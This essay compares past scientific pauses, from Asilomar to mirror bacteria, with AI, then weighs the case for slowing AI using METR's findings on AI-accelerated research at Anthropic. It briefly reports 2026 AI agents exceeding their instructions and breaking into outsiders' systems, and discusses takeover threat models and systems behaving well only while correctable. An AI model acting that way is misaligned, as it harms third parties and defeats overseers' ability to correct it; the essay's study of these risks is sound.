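
### What the caution cost, and what it taught

The early rules stayed largely intact until the end of 1978. While officials and members of Congress were considering tighter regulation, it was awkward for the NIH to relax the rules. The largest changes came in the early 1980s. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools.

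The rules changed because biologists learned that the feared outcomes were much less likely than they had thought. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Biologists also found that species exchange DNA in nature. Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done without any documented hazard to public health.

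But the restrictions also slowed research. Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to take his attempt to make human insulin in bacteria to a British germ-warfare establishment, because it had a P4 laboratory he could use. He recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that his team spent a month there, changing clothes and showering on the way in and out, and failed. The seven-month moratorium and the rules together probably set the field back by two or three years at most, and most of that delay came from the rules.

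Scientists also spent years in hearings. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1977 Berg himself told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Some residents of Cambridge had taken the scientists' caution as proof that the work was dangerous.

Watson has a point if one judges the moratorium by what biologists know now. Fredrickson rejects such hindsight because nobody in 1975 could have known that the hazards would not appear. He is right about the decision to pause, which placed little burden on researchers and covered only the experiments that looked most dangerous. His argument is less convincing for keeping strict rules until late 1978, because by then there was evidence for relaxing them.

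### Weapons, ethics and the guest list

Critics have long complained that the scientists decided which questions to discuss as well as how to answer them. The activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Brenner said most people read it and threw it away. Nobody from the group attended, and one member, Jonathan King, thought a single left-wing critic among 150 scientists would have been "a set-up". According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on genetic technologies, Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

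The conference's most serious omission was biological warfare. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then excluded the subject from discussion. The plasmid group had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left this out. Baltimore explained that the participants were split over whether any research should be permanently off limits. They settled for a sentence about experiments too dangerous for "the type of containment available today".

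Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Fredrickson's list of participants includes five Soviet scientists, but there is no reason to think that discussing weapons at Asilomar would have stopped the programme. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but the Soviet government violated it.

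Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left out ethics and law because there was little time, and because they thought it premature to debate the genetic engineering of people when the urgent question was whether an experiment might make somebody ill. This defence is reasonable for human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but not for weapons, since Baltimore did not think that danger was remote. Biologists returned to the subject at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a historian's account of the meeting in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes biowarfare as one of the main topics of debate.

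### Influenza research, 2012 to 2025

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health authorities. Critics feared that the work would lead to an accident or that somebody would copy it.

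On 20 January 2012 the two men and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research of this kind, which ended up lasting a year. An American advisory board had asked them to withhold details of their experiments, but it reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers. Both papers appeared in full by the summer. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, saying that they had explained the benefits and that governments had had time to review their rules. Those with American funding had to wait a little longer for a new review procedure. The pause prevented or postponed a year's work on transmission, but it did not settle whether the benefits justified the risk.

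The US government imposed the next pause. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October the White House stopped funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The order halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten. Some of the exempted projects concerned MERS, and researchers needed infected animals to test treatments for it, so the original order had evidently been too broad.

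During the pause, the NIH commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and its advisers concluded that only a small share of such research needed extra scrutiny. The government ended the funding pause in December 2017, after just over three years, and introduced case-by-case review. By 2019 reviewers had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, but scientists still disagreed about whether to do the experiments.

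On 5 May 2025, a day before a broader review policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research. He also ended such funding in countries like China and Iran, and gave his science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, and some of the scientists affected said their work posed no such danger. The 120 days passed without the new policy, which left the pause with no real end date and researchers unable to tell what they would have to do to resume.

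### Edited embryos

By 2015 a cheap gene-editing method called CRISPR had made it plausible to make changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person would pass on to their children. *Trust in Science* compares what followed with the 1970s, when informal discussions also led to a published appeal and then to a large conference. Berg and Baltimore were involved both times. In spring 2015 they were among the scientists who discouraged any attempt to make edited babies, and in December Baltimore chaired an international summit. Its organisers declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until there was good evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus".

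Unlike the scientists of 1974, they did not ask for a halt to laboratory research. They also relied on every fertility clinic and university in the world to respect the consensus, and no organization was responsible for checking compliance.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy, and safe ways to keep the father from infecting the children already existed. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. He had known about the international statements and claimed to be acting within their spirit, which shows how loosely they were worded.

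In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. They suggested that each country commit to a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. Baltimore thought a moratorium too rigid for a fast-moving science, and no such agreement followed. However, many countries ban the practice by law, and since late 2015 Congress has prevented American regulators from considering applications to try it.

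Meanwhile, scientists continued to edit embryos in the laboratory and found that CRISPR sometimes removes large pieces of a chromosome, or all of it. This strengthened the case for waiting. The restraint has prevented little research, and few patients need embryo editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already choose an unaffected embryo.

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The same year investors put $30 million into Preventive, a San Francisco company that wants to develop embryo editing to prevent disease, and another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Both companies said they would begin with research and not rush into pregnancies. By November 2026 a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria had discussed whether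 South Africa should allow heritable editing at all, according to a news item listed beside the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. He Jiankui had defied other scientists more or less alone, but companies with money and lawyers can look for a country that permits the work.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and all known life uses the same form of each. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A whole bacterium made of them might be dangerous for the same reason. Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognise or destroy it.

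In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to support attempts. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that research. Their warning came much earlier in the technology's development than Berg's, which he and his colleagues wrote when laboratories could already do the experiments.

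Since then philanthropists have paid for a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to bring scientists and officials together. Researchers met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells. Few scientists publicly defend making a mirror cell, so the restraint has held, but it has hardly been tested because nobody is able to make one.

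So far the lost research is mainly a few projects like Adamala's, but more could be lost if the restrictions spread to earlier steps. At Manchester, scientists disagreed about mirror-image ribosomes. Ribosomes build proteins, and mirror-image versions might help chemists make new drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

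## Do the earlier cases tell us anything about AI?

Physicists and biologists, like AI researchers now, had to decide whether to hold back work before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Their cases show that scientists can stop some kinds of research for months or even years without a law requiring it. They are much weaker evidence on whether companies would stop work that earns them money. They are also few and famous, so they may not be typical.

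### The cases compared

The table sets seven cases beside AI in late 2026. The entries are rough judgements, and the first column includes the outcome.

| Case and outcome | Research community | Common funder or regulator | Physical input to control | Commercial stakes | Military rivalry | Precise hazard | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–46: failed abroad, held in America | Small | None at first, then an official committee | Uranium, for a while | Distant | Extreme | Yes | When publication was safe |
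| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50: failed | Small | Each government | Yes, from state plants | None | Extreme | Yes | None from most advisers |
| Test ban, 1963: partly succeeded | Government laboratories | Each government | None restricted | Minor | Extreme | Yes, fallout | None |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75: held | Small | NIH, for most American work | Some laboratory materials | Low at first | Real, but kept off the agenda | Yes, two types of experiment | Better evidence or containment |
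| Bird flu, 2012–13: held for a year | Very small | NIH, for some of it | Specialised laboratories | Low | Low | Yes | 60 days, then a review of the rules |
| Edited babies, 2015–18: broken | Clinics worldwide | None | No | Growing | None | Yes | Safety and "broad societal consensus" |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024: held, barely tested | Small | Several funders | Mirror-image molecules | Low | Low | Yes | Compelling evidence of safety |
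| AI, late 2026: no general slowdown | Very large | None | Advanced chips | Very high | High | Only in part | None agreed |

AI compares badly with the successful cases on most points. The NIH could withhold money from biologists who broke its rules, but AI companies raise their own money and already sell their products widely. People can describe some AI hazards exactly, such as automated hacking, but "loss of control" covers many different scenarios. The Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for resuming development, but it named nobody to judge whether they had been met.

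Chips are the main exception, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of them. The nearest precedent is uranium. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the Second World War, but that low-grade ore is too abundant for such control to last. Control over chips may weaken too, since matching an older model takes less computing power every year. Inspectors would also have trouble telling what the chips were used for. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that a data centre that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine.

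Seven cases are too few to establish the effects of seven features, especially when the features tend to occur together. For example, a precise hazard can't explain why some attempts succeeded, since the failed attempts had one too. Military rivalry can work either against restraint or in favor of it. It doomed the appeal against the hydrogen bomb, but it was also why American physicists agreed to keep secrets.

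Comparing similar attempts is more informative. Many of the same physicists tried to withhold the same kind of paper in 1939 and again in 1940. They succeeded only the second time, when they had an official committee, a war was under way and they no longer needed French consent. Some of the same people led the appeals about recombinant DNA and edited babies, but only the recombinant DNA appeal had a major funder behind it and a date for reconsidering. These pairs suggest that an official body with some power over the researchers makes restraint more likely to last.

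### Grace's case studies

People worried about AI had often cited Szilard and Asilomar as examples of scientists who foresaw a danger and reduced it. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two studies by Katja Grace that checked these stories.

After a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, started from six features that made AI safety work look unpromising. The danger was new and complicated to predict, and few eminent scientists worried about it. The remedies would be of little use if the danger did not exist. Researchers were acting at least fifteen years ahead and would get little feedback on whether they were helping. If past efforts with these features had always failed, AI safety work would probably fail too.

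Grace found that the Asilomar effort had four of the six. It differed in that eminent biologists led it and laboratories could already do the experiments in question. AI has since become more like Asilomar in both respects. Hinton and Bengio now give warnings themselves, and more than a thousand AI company employees have written that their employers may be close to automating AI research.

AI has become less like Asilomar in other ways. Grace reports the astronomer Martin Rees's view that biologists could reach a voluntary consensus because their field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make consensus harder now. Paul Berg told her that people later lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because they saw its commercial prospects. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies get involved. AI researchers can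 no longer do this because companies are already involved.

But business interests did not undermine the safety rules. Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, yet Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. So the precedent is more encouraging for AI safety standards than for a ban.

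Grace could not tell whether the biologists would have stopped for longer if the danger had looked worse. A complete halt would have been a far greater sacrifice than a few months' delay to some experiments. Many of the scientists wanted to get back to work and avoid outside regulation. They tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had raised the alarm about Berg's experiment, admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

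She also asked what the Asilomar precautions would have achieved against a real danger. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and better precautions halve the chance. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. Korzekwa sees a similar problem for AI. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but a single AI system might endanger everybody, so restraint that works most of the time could still be inadequate.

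In her other study, Grace gives Szilard less credit than the popular story does. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had independently checked them. Szilard's secrecy campaign probably slowed the German bomb project somewhat, but this may not have mattered, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter to Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the American project to speed up later.

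Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew a harsher lesson from the atomic scientists' experience, concluding that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. In *Linkpost*, a review of their report, Langosco (2022) was not fully convinced but agreed that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved. AI researchers have one advantage here, because some of the people who say they are worried about AI run the companies developing it.

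### The case that the precedents favour restraint

Grace returned to the subject seven years later because people who feared that AI might cause human extinction seemed unwilling even to consider slowing it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that they were wrong to see this as radical, since societies slow down valuable technologies all the time. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Few countries try to genetically modify people, although Grace thought that doing so would make a country more competitive.

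She also thought that economic pressure to develop new technology is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, then began collecting cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

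- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate to offset global warming, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- More nuclear power might be worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the countries that restrict it, and save 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic.

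Korzekwa, who summarised this research, thinks social norms explain much of the restraint, particularly when regulators enforced them. Prestigious scientists have a lot of influence over such norms early in a technology's development, which can also make the norms fragile. Climate scientists had long treated geoengineering research as taboo, but after the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

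The history of nuclear power suggests that limiting a technology's use can also slow its development. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Limiting use might slow AI development less, because developers can improve a model inside the company before anyone else uses it.

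Countries have shown restraint even where their armies had something to gain. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Between 31 and 38 countries seriously considered or worked on nuclear weapons, and most of them stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage.

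Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race at all. In her simplest model, each of two players can build a weapon for 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. A player who builds alone now loses 1 unit on average, so it is better to abstain if the other player abstains. But if the other player builds, a player loses 6 units on average by building and 10 by abstaining, so building is better.

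With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and abstaining is always better if it is above 90%. Grace invented the payoffs, so these percentages are not estimates of the real risk. The model does show that a rival's efforts are not always a reason to race.

Together, these examples are good evidence that people can decline profitable or militarily useful technology, sometimes for decades, without a world government.

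### The case that AI is too different

The best argument against relying on these precedents is that AI developers expect to keep much of the value they create. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt his own cases. A vaccine company might have saved many lives by finishing two months sooner, but it would not necessarily have earned much more. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which no electricity company can charge for.

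Maas identified three conditions that seem to have helped countries or institutions give up technologies on their own. The technology needed long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Public unease has grown since then, as the polls on the speed of AI development show, but AI companies still sell each generation of models while they develop the next. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that politicians will find it harder to support strict rules for AI because a developer can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later.

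The successful pauses also required people to give up little. In 1974, biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months, and those who oppose mirror bacteria are forgoing something nobody can make. Taboos seem to work best before many people have built careers on a technology, and AI passed that stage long ago.

Some biologists now doubt that the methods of the 1975 Asilomar meeting suit even their own field. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, one of the five themes was biotechnology "beyond conventional containment". An organiser's account, *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, explains that the first meeting led people to equate safety with keeping engineered organisms physically contained. Containment doesn't help with genetically modified crops, which farmers plant outdoors. AI has the same problem, because companies usually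 develop models to release them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Because of these differences, the precedents give little reason to expect AI companies to halt their main business voluntarily. The differences weaken the case for regulation less, since governments restricted nuclear power despite its value.

### Which cases go uncounted

Both arguments rely on examples chosen because they were famous or fitted the subject. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until a meeting can sort out the issues. It counts at least two, with several other contenders, which is far too few to estimate how often the method works. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out that if there are few successful early efforts against unfamiliar dangers, this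 could be because such efforts usually fail or because hardly anyone has tried.

Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember the weapons that countries built, while those that countries decided against get little attention or leave no public record. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or abandonment, but he says many need much more analysis.

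A list of abandoned technologies cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the technologies that people pursued despite the warnings. Restraint in 160 cases would be the norm if there were 200 dangerous technologies that people could have pursued, but rare if there were 10,000, and nobody has a reliable count.

Many of the listed cases may not involve caution. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that cost helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. AI Impacts lists airships as a plausible case but says it has not investigated any of the cases on that part of its list.

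Even detailed records may not show why someone abandoned a technology, since officials often have several reasons at once. A government may worry about a weapon's dangers and also want to save money. Such a case is weak evidence about AI because it does not show what the government would have done if the weapon had been cheap and obviously useful.

### Lessons that survive the doubts

A few sound examples are enough to show that people sometimes give up valuable technologies over safety or ethics, so it is wrong to say that they will inevitably develop anything profitable. That belief can also do harm if it persuades people not to try restraint. But the examples don't show how likely restraint is in AI, and people claim too much when they cite Asilomar as proof that it will work or the hydrogen bomb as proof that it won't.

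The comparison between 1939 and 1940 also still holds, because it doesn't depend on the number of other cases. For AI, the equivalent of the physicists' official committee would be an institution that could make developers comply through law, money or access to chips.

It also helps to decide in advance what will end a pause and who will decide when that condition is met. Berg and his colleagues planned a meeting within months, and biologists could accept the wait. An AI pause could drag on, as the 2025 pause on American gain-of-function research did, unless governments and developers agree beforehand on the tests a model must pass.

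## What is the case for slowing AI down?

The fact that scientists have sometimes held back dangerous work does not show that AI developers should. Advocates of a slowdown argue that companies are learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to check and correct them, and that slowing down would allow time to catch up. They disagree about how much time is needed. Some want development stopped altogether, while others would let it continue with delays between models.

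### The argument and the evidence it needs

The argument has four steps:

1. AI capabilities are advancing faster than the means of checking AI systems and correcting them.
2. Some of the failures that could result would be impossible to undo.
3. People could use extra time to make the systems safer.
4. So governments and companies should buy time by slowing capabilities down.

The claim about speed compares how fast AI capabilities are improving with how fast people are getting better at checking and correcting AI. Researchers can roughly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well people can check and correct AI, so the evidence on that point is mostly individual cases in which the checks fell short.

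People usually make technology safer by trial and error. Engineers, for example, study crashed aircraft and improve the next design. This doesn't work if a failure is permanent, as it might be if an AI system escaped human control for good. No experiment can safely test this possibility, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as signs that AI systems resist correction in small ways or get better at acting without supervision.

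Slowing AI down gives researchers more time to work on safety, but the extra time helps only if safety work slows down less than capabilities do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capabilities are 12 units short of a dangerous level and advance by 12 units a year, while safety work advances by 4. Capabilities reach the dangerous level in one year, after 4 units of safety work. Halving the speed of capabilities allows two years and 8 units. But safety researchers also study new models and use them as assistants, so slower capabilities could slow their work too. If the speed of safety work also halves, it advances by only 4 units in the two years, the same as without the slowdown.

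Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the conclusion, because a slowdown might be unenforceable, let a rival country take the lead, or sacrifice benefits that outweigh the harm it prevents.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI models help build better models, which then help more, capabilities could outpace the checks on them without anyone deciding to go faster. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave this as his first reason for wanting to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

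The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

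METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The benchmark evidence came from an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models had risen on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

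METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80% guess is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. People were still running the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

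Employees thought they had gained far more. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

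The amount of code employees write raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated from this that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, AI coding tools must have more than doubled what each researcher achieved.

An extreme case shows why the quality of the code matters. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results and twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running more experiments, or that much of the extra code is worth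 little. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. A commenter on Kwa's post said that AI let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

There are also good reasons to doubt the doubling. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

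Zvi concedes that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. He also says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human help, less than a year away. METR's evidence doesn't establish that, since METR found people still directing the work. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project and it was not confident.

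Anthropic had earlier given the public a lower figure. Its August 2026 risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it admitted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The public wording may have been literally true, but few readers would have taken it to mean 1.97.

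Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on the judgement of METR's staff, who did not all agree. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely. A full doubling is less certain, and METR did not examine any other company in this way.

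### Are the checks falling behind?

METR has also examined how well Anthropic judges the risks of automating its own research. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

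Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities useful for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". In 2026, AI agents at several companies exceeded their instructions, and some broke into outsiders' computer systems.

These cases show that the checks are weak, but showing that they are improving more slowly than capabilities would require a record of how good they were a few years ago. Still, if evaluators increasingly struggle to measure what a model can do, they will probably also struggle to certify that it is safe.

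### Three versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want AI development stopped. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves as its developers want, but nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. The system may have acquired a strange goal that happened to produce good behaviour in training. A superintelligence with such a goal would have reasons to get rid of people who were in its way, and would be able to do so.

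Yudkowsky and Soares add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any the developers had tested. They expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques. They therefore want countries to agree to supervise advanced chips and ban research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. They want this halt to last until people understand the problem well enough to solve it, and they don't think anyone is close.

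The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible but accepts that it might have to end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that stopping AI research and development now would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Under this proposal, the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. The group doubts that an American slowdown alone would be enough, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

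Amodei wants companies to keep training AI models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believed people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In September he had written that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

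Zvi points out that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out in time that it could not. The promise to stop is worth little unless someone can say what evidence would trigger it. Zvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but leave his other two reasons in place, so his answer would be informative.

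A different criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is that their near-certainty depends on general reasoning and on analogies with evolution and failed engineering projects, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Someone who finds that reasoning plausible but far from certain could still want a long slowdown.

The main disagreement is therefore about how difficult alignment is. If it mostly takes careful engineering on models like today's, an extra year or two might accomplish a lot. But a system that behaves well while people can correct it might behave differently once they cannot. In that case, good results on today's models could be misleading, and another year of collecting them would not help much.

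### What would people do with the time?

Amodei thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own, and they were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Now, he thinks, people could use the time to:

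- study current models and improve methods of alignment
- align and safeguard each new model properly
- let outside evaluators confirm that companies have done this, including in their training processes
- debate in public how society should use AI

The people who asked for a pause in 2023 wanted audited safety protocols, liability rules and new public institutions. Little of this required models more advanced than GPT-4. Amodei's own plan of 2026 includes outside evaluators, common safety standards and talks between governments, all of which take a long time to arrange. If people had started in 2023, these measures might have been ready when the models became dangerous.

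Amodei's objection is fairly convincing about technical research but much less so about institutions. Governments could write liability laws without companies stopping training, but a pause would have given them longer to do it before more powerful models arrived. They might also have wasted that time, since few were ready to act.

The same objection can also be repeated indefinitely. Researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, so someone could argue for waiting until then to slow down. Models that more closely resemble the systems people fear are more useful to study, but also more dangerous to have. Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and in his view people who wait for the most informative model may wait too long. To avoid this, Amodei would have to say in advance which capability would make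 a model too dangerous to build yet, however much researchers could learn from it.

The timing also depends on whether AI can do safety research. If it can, a month of delay in 2026 produces much more safety research than a month in 2023 would have, which supports Amodei's preference for slowing down later. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" and does not expect them to bring a solution within a year or two. Researchers would also be relying on AI systems to help determine whether those same systems can be trusted. They could check some of the results, but a subtle mistake in an argument about safety is harder to find than a bug that crashes a program.

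### Is pacing far too little?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei's proposal to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, and replied that the driver needs to stop the car. After Amodei's November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a more accurate figure for the proposal.

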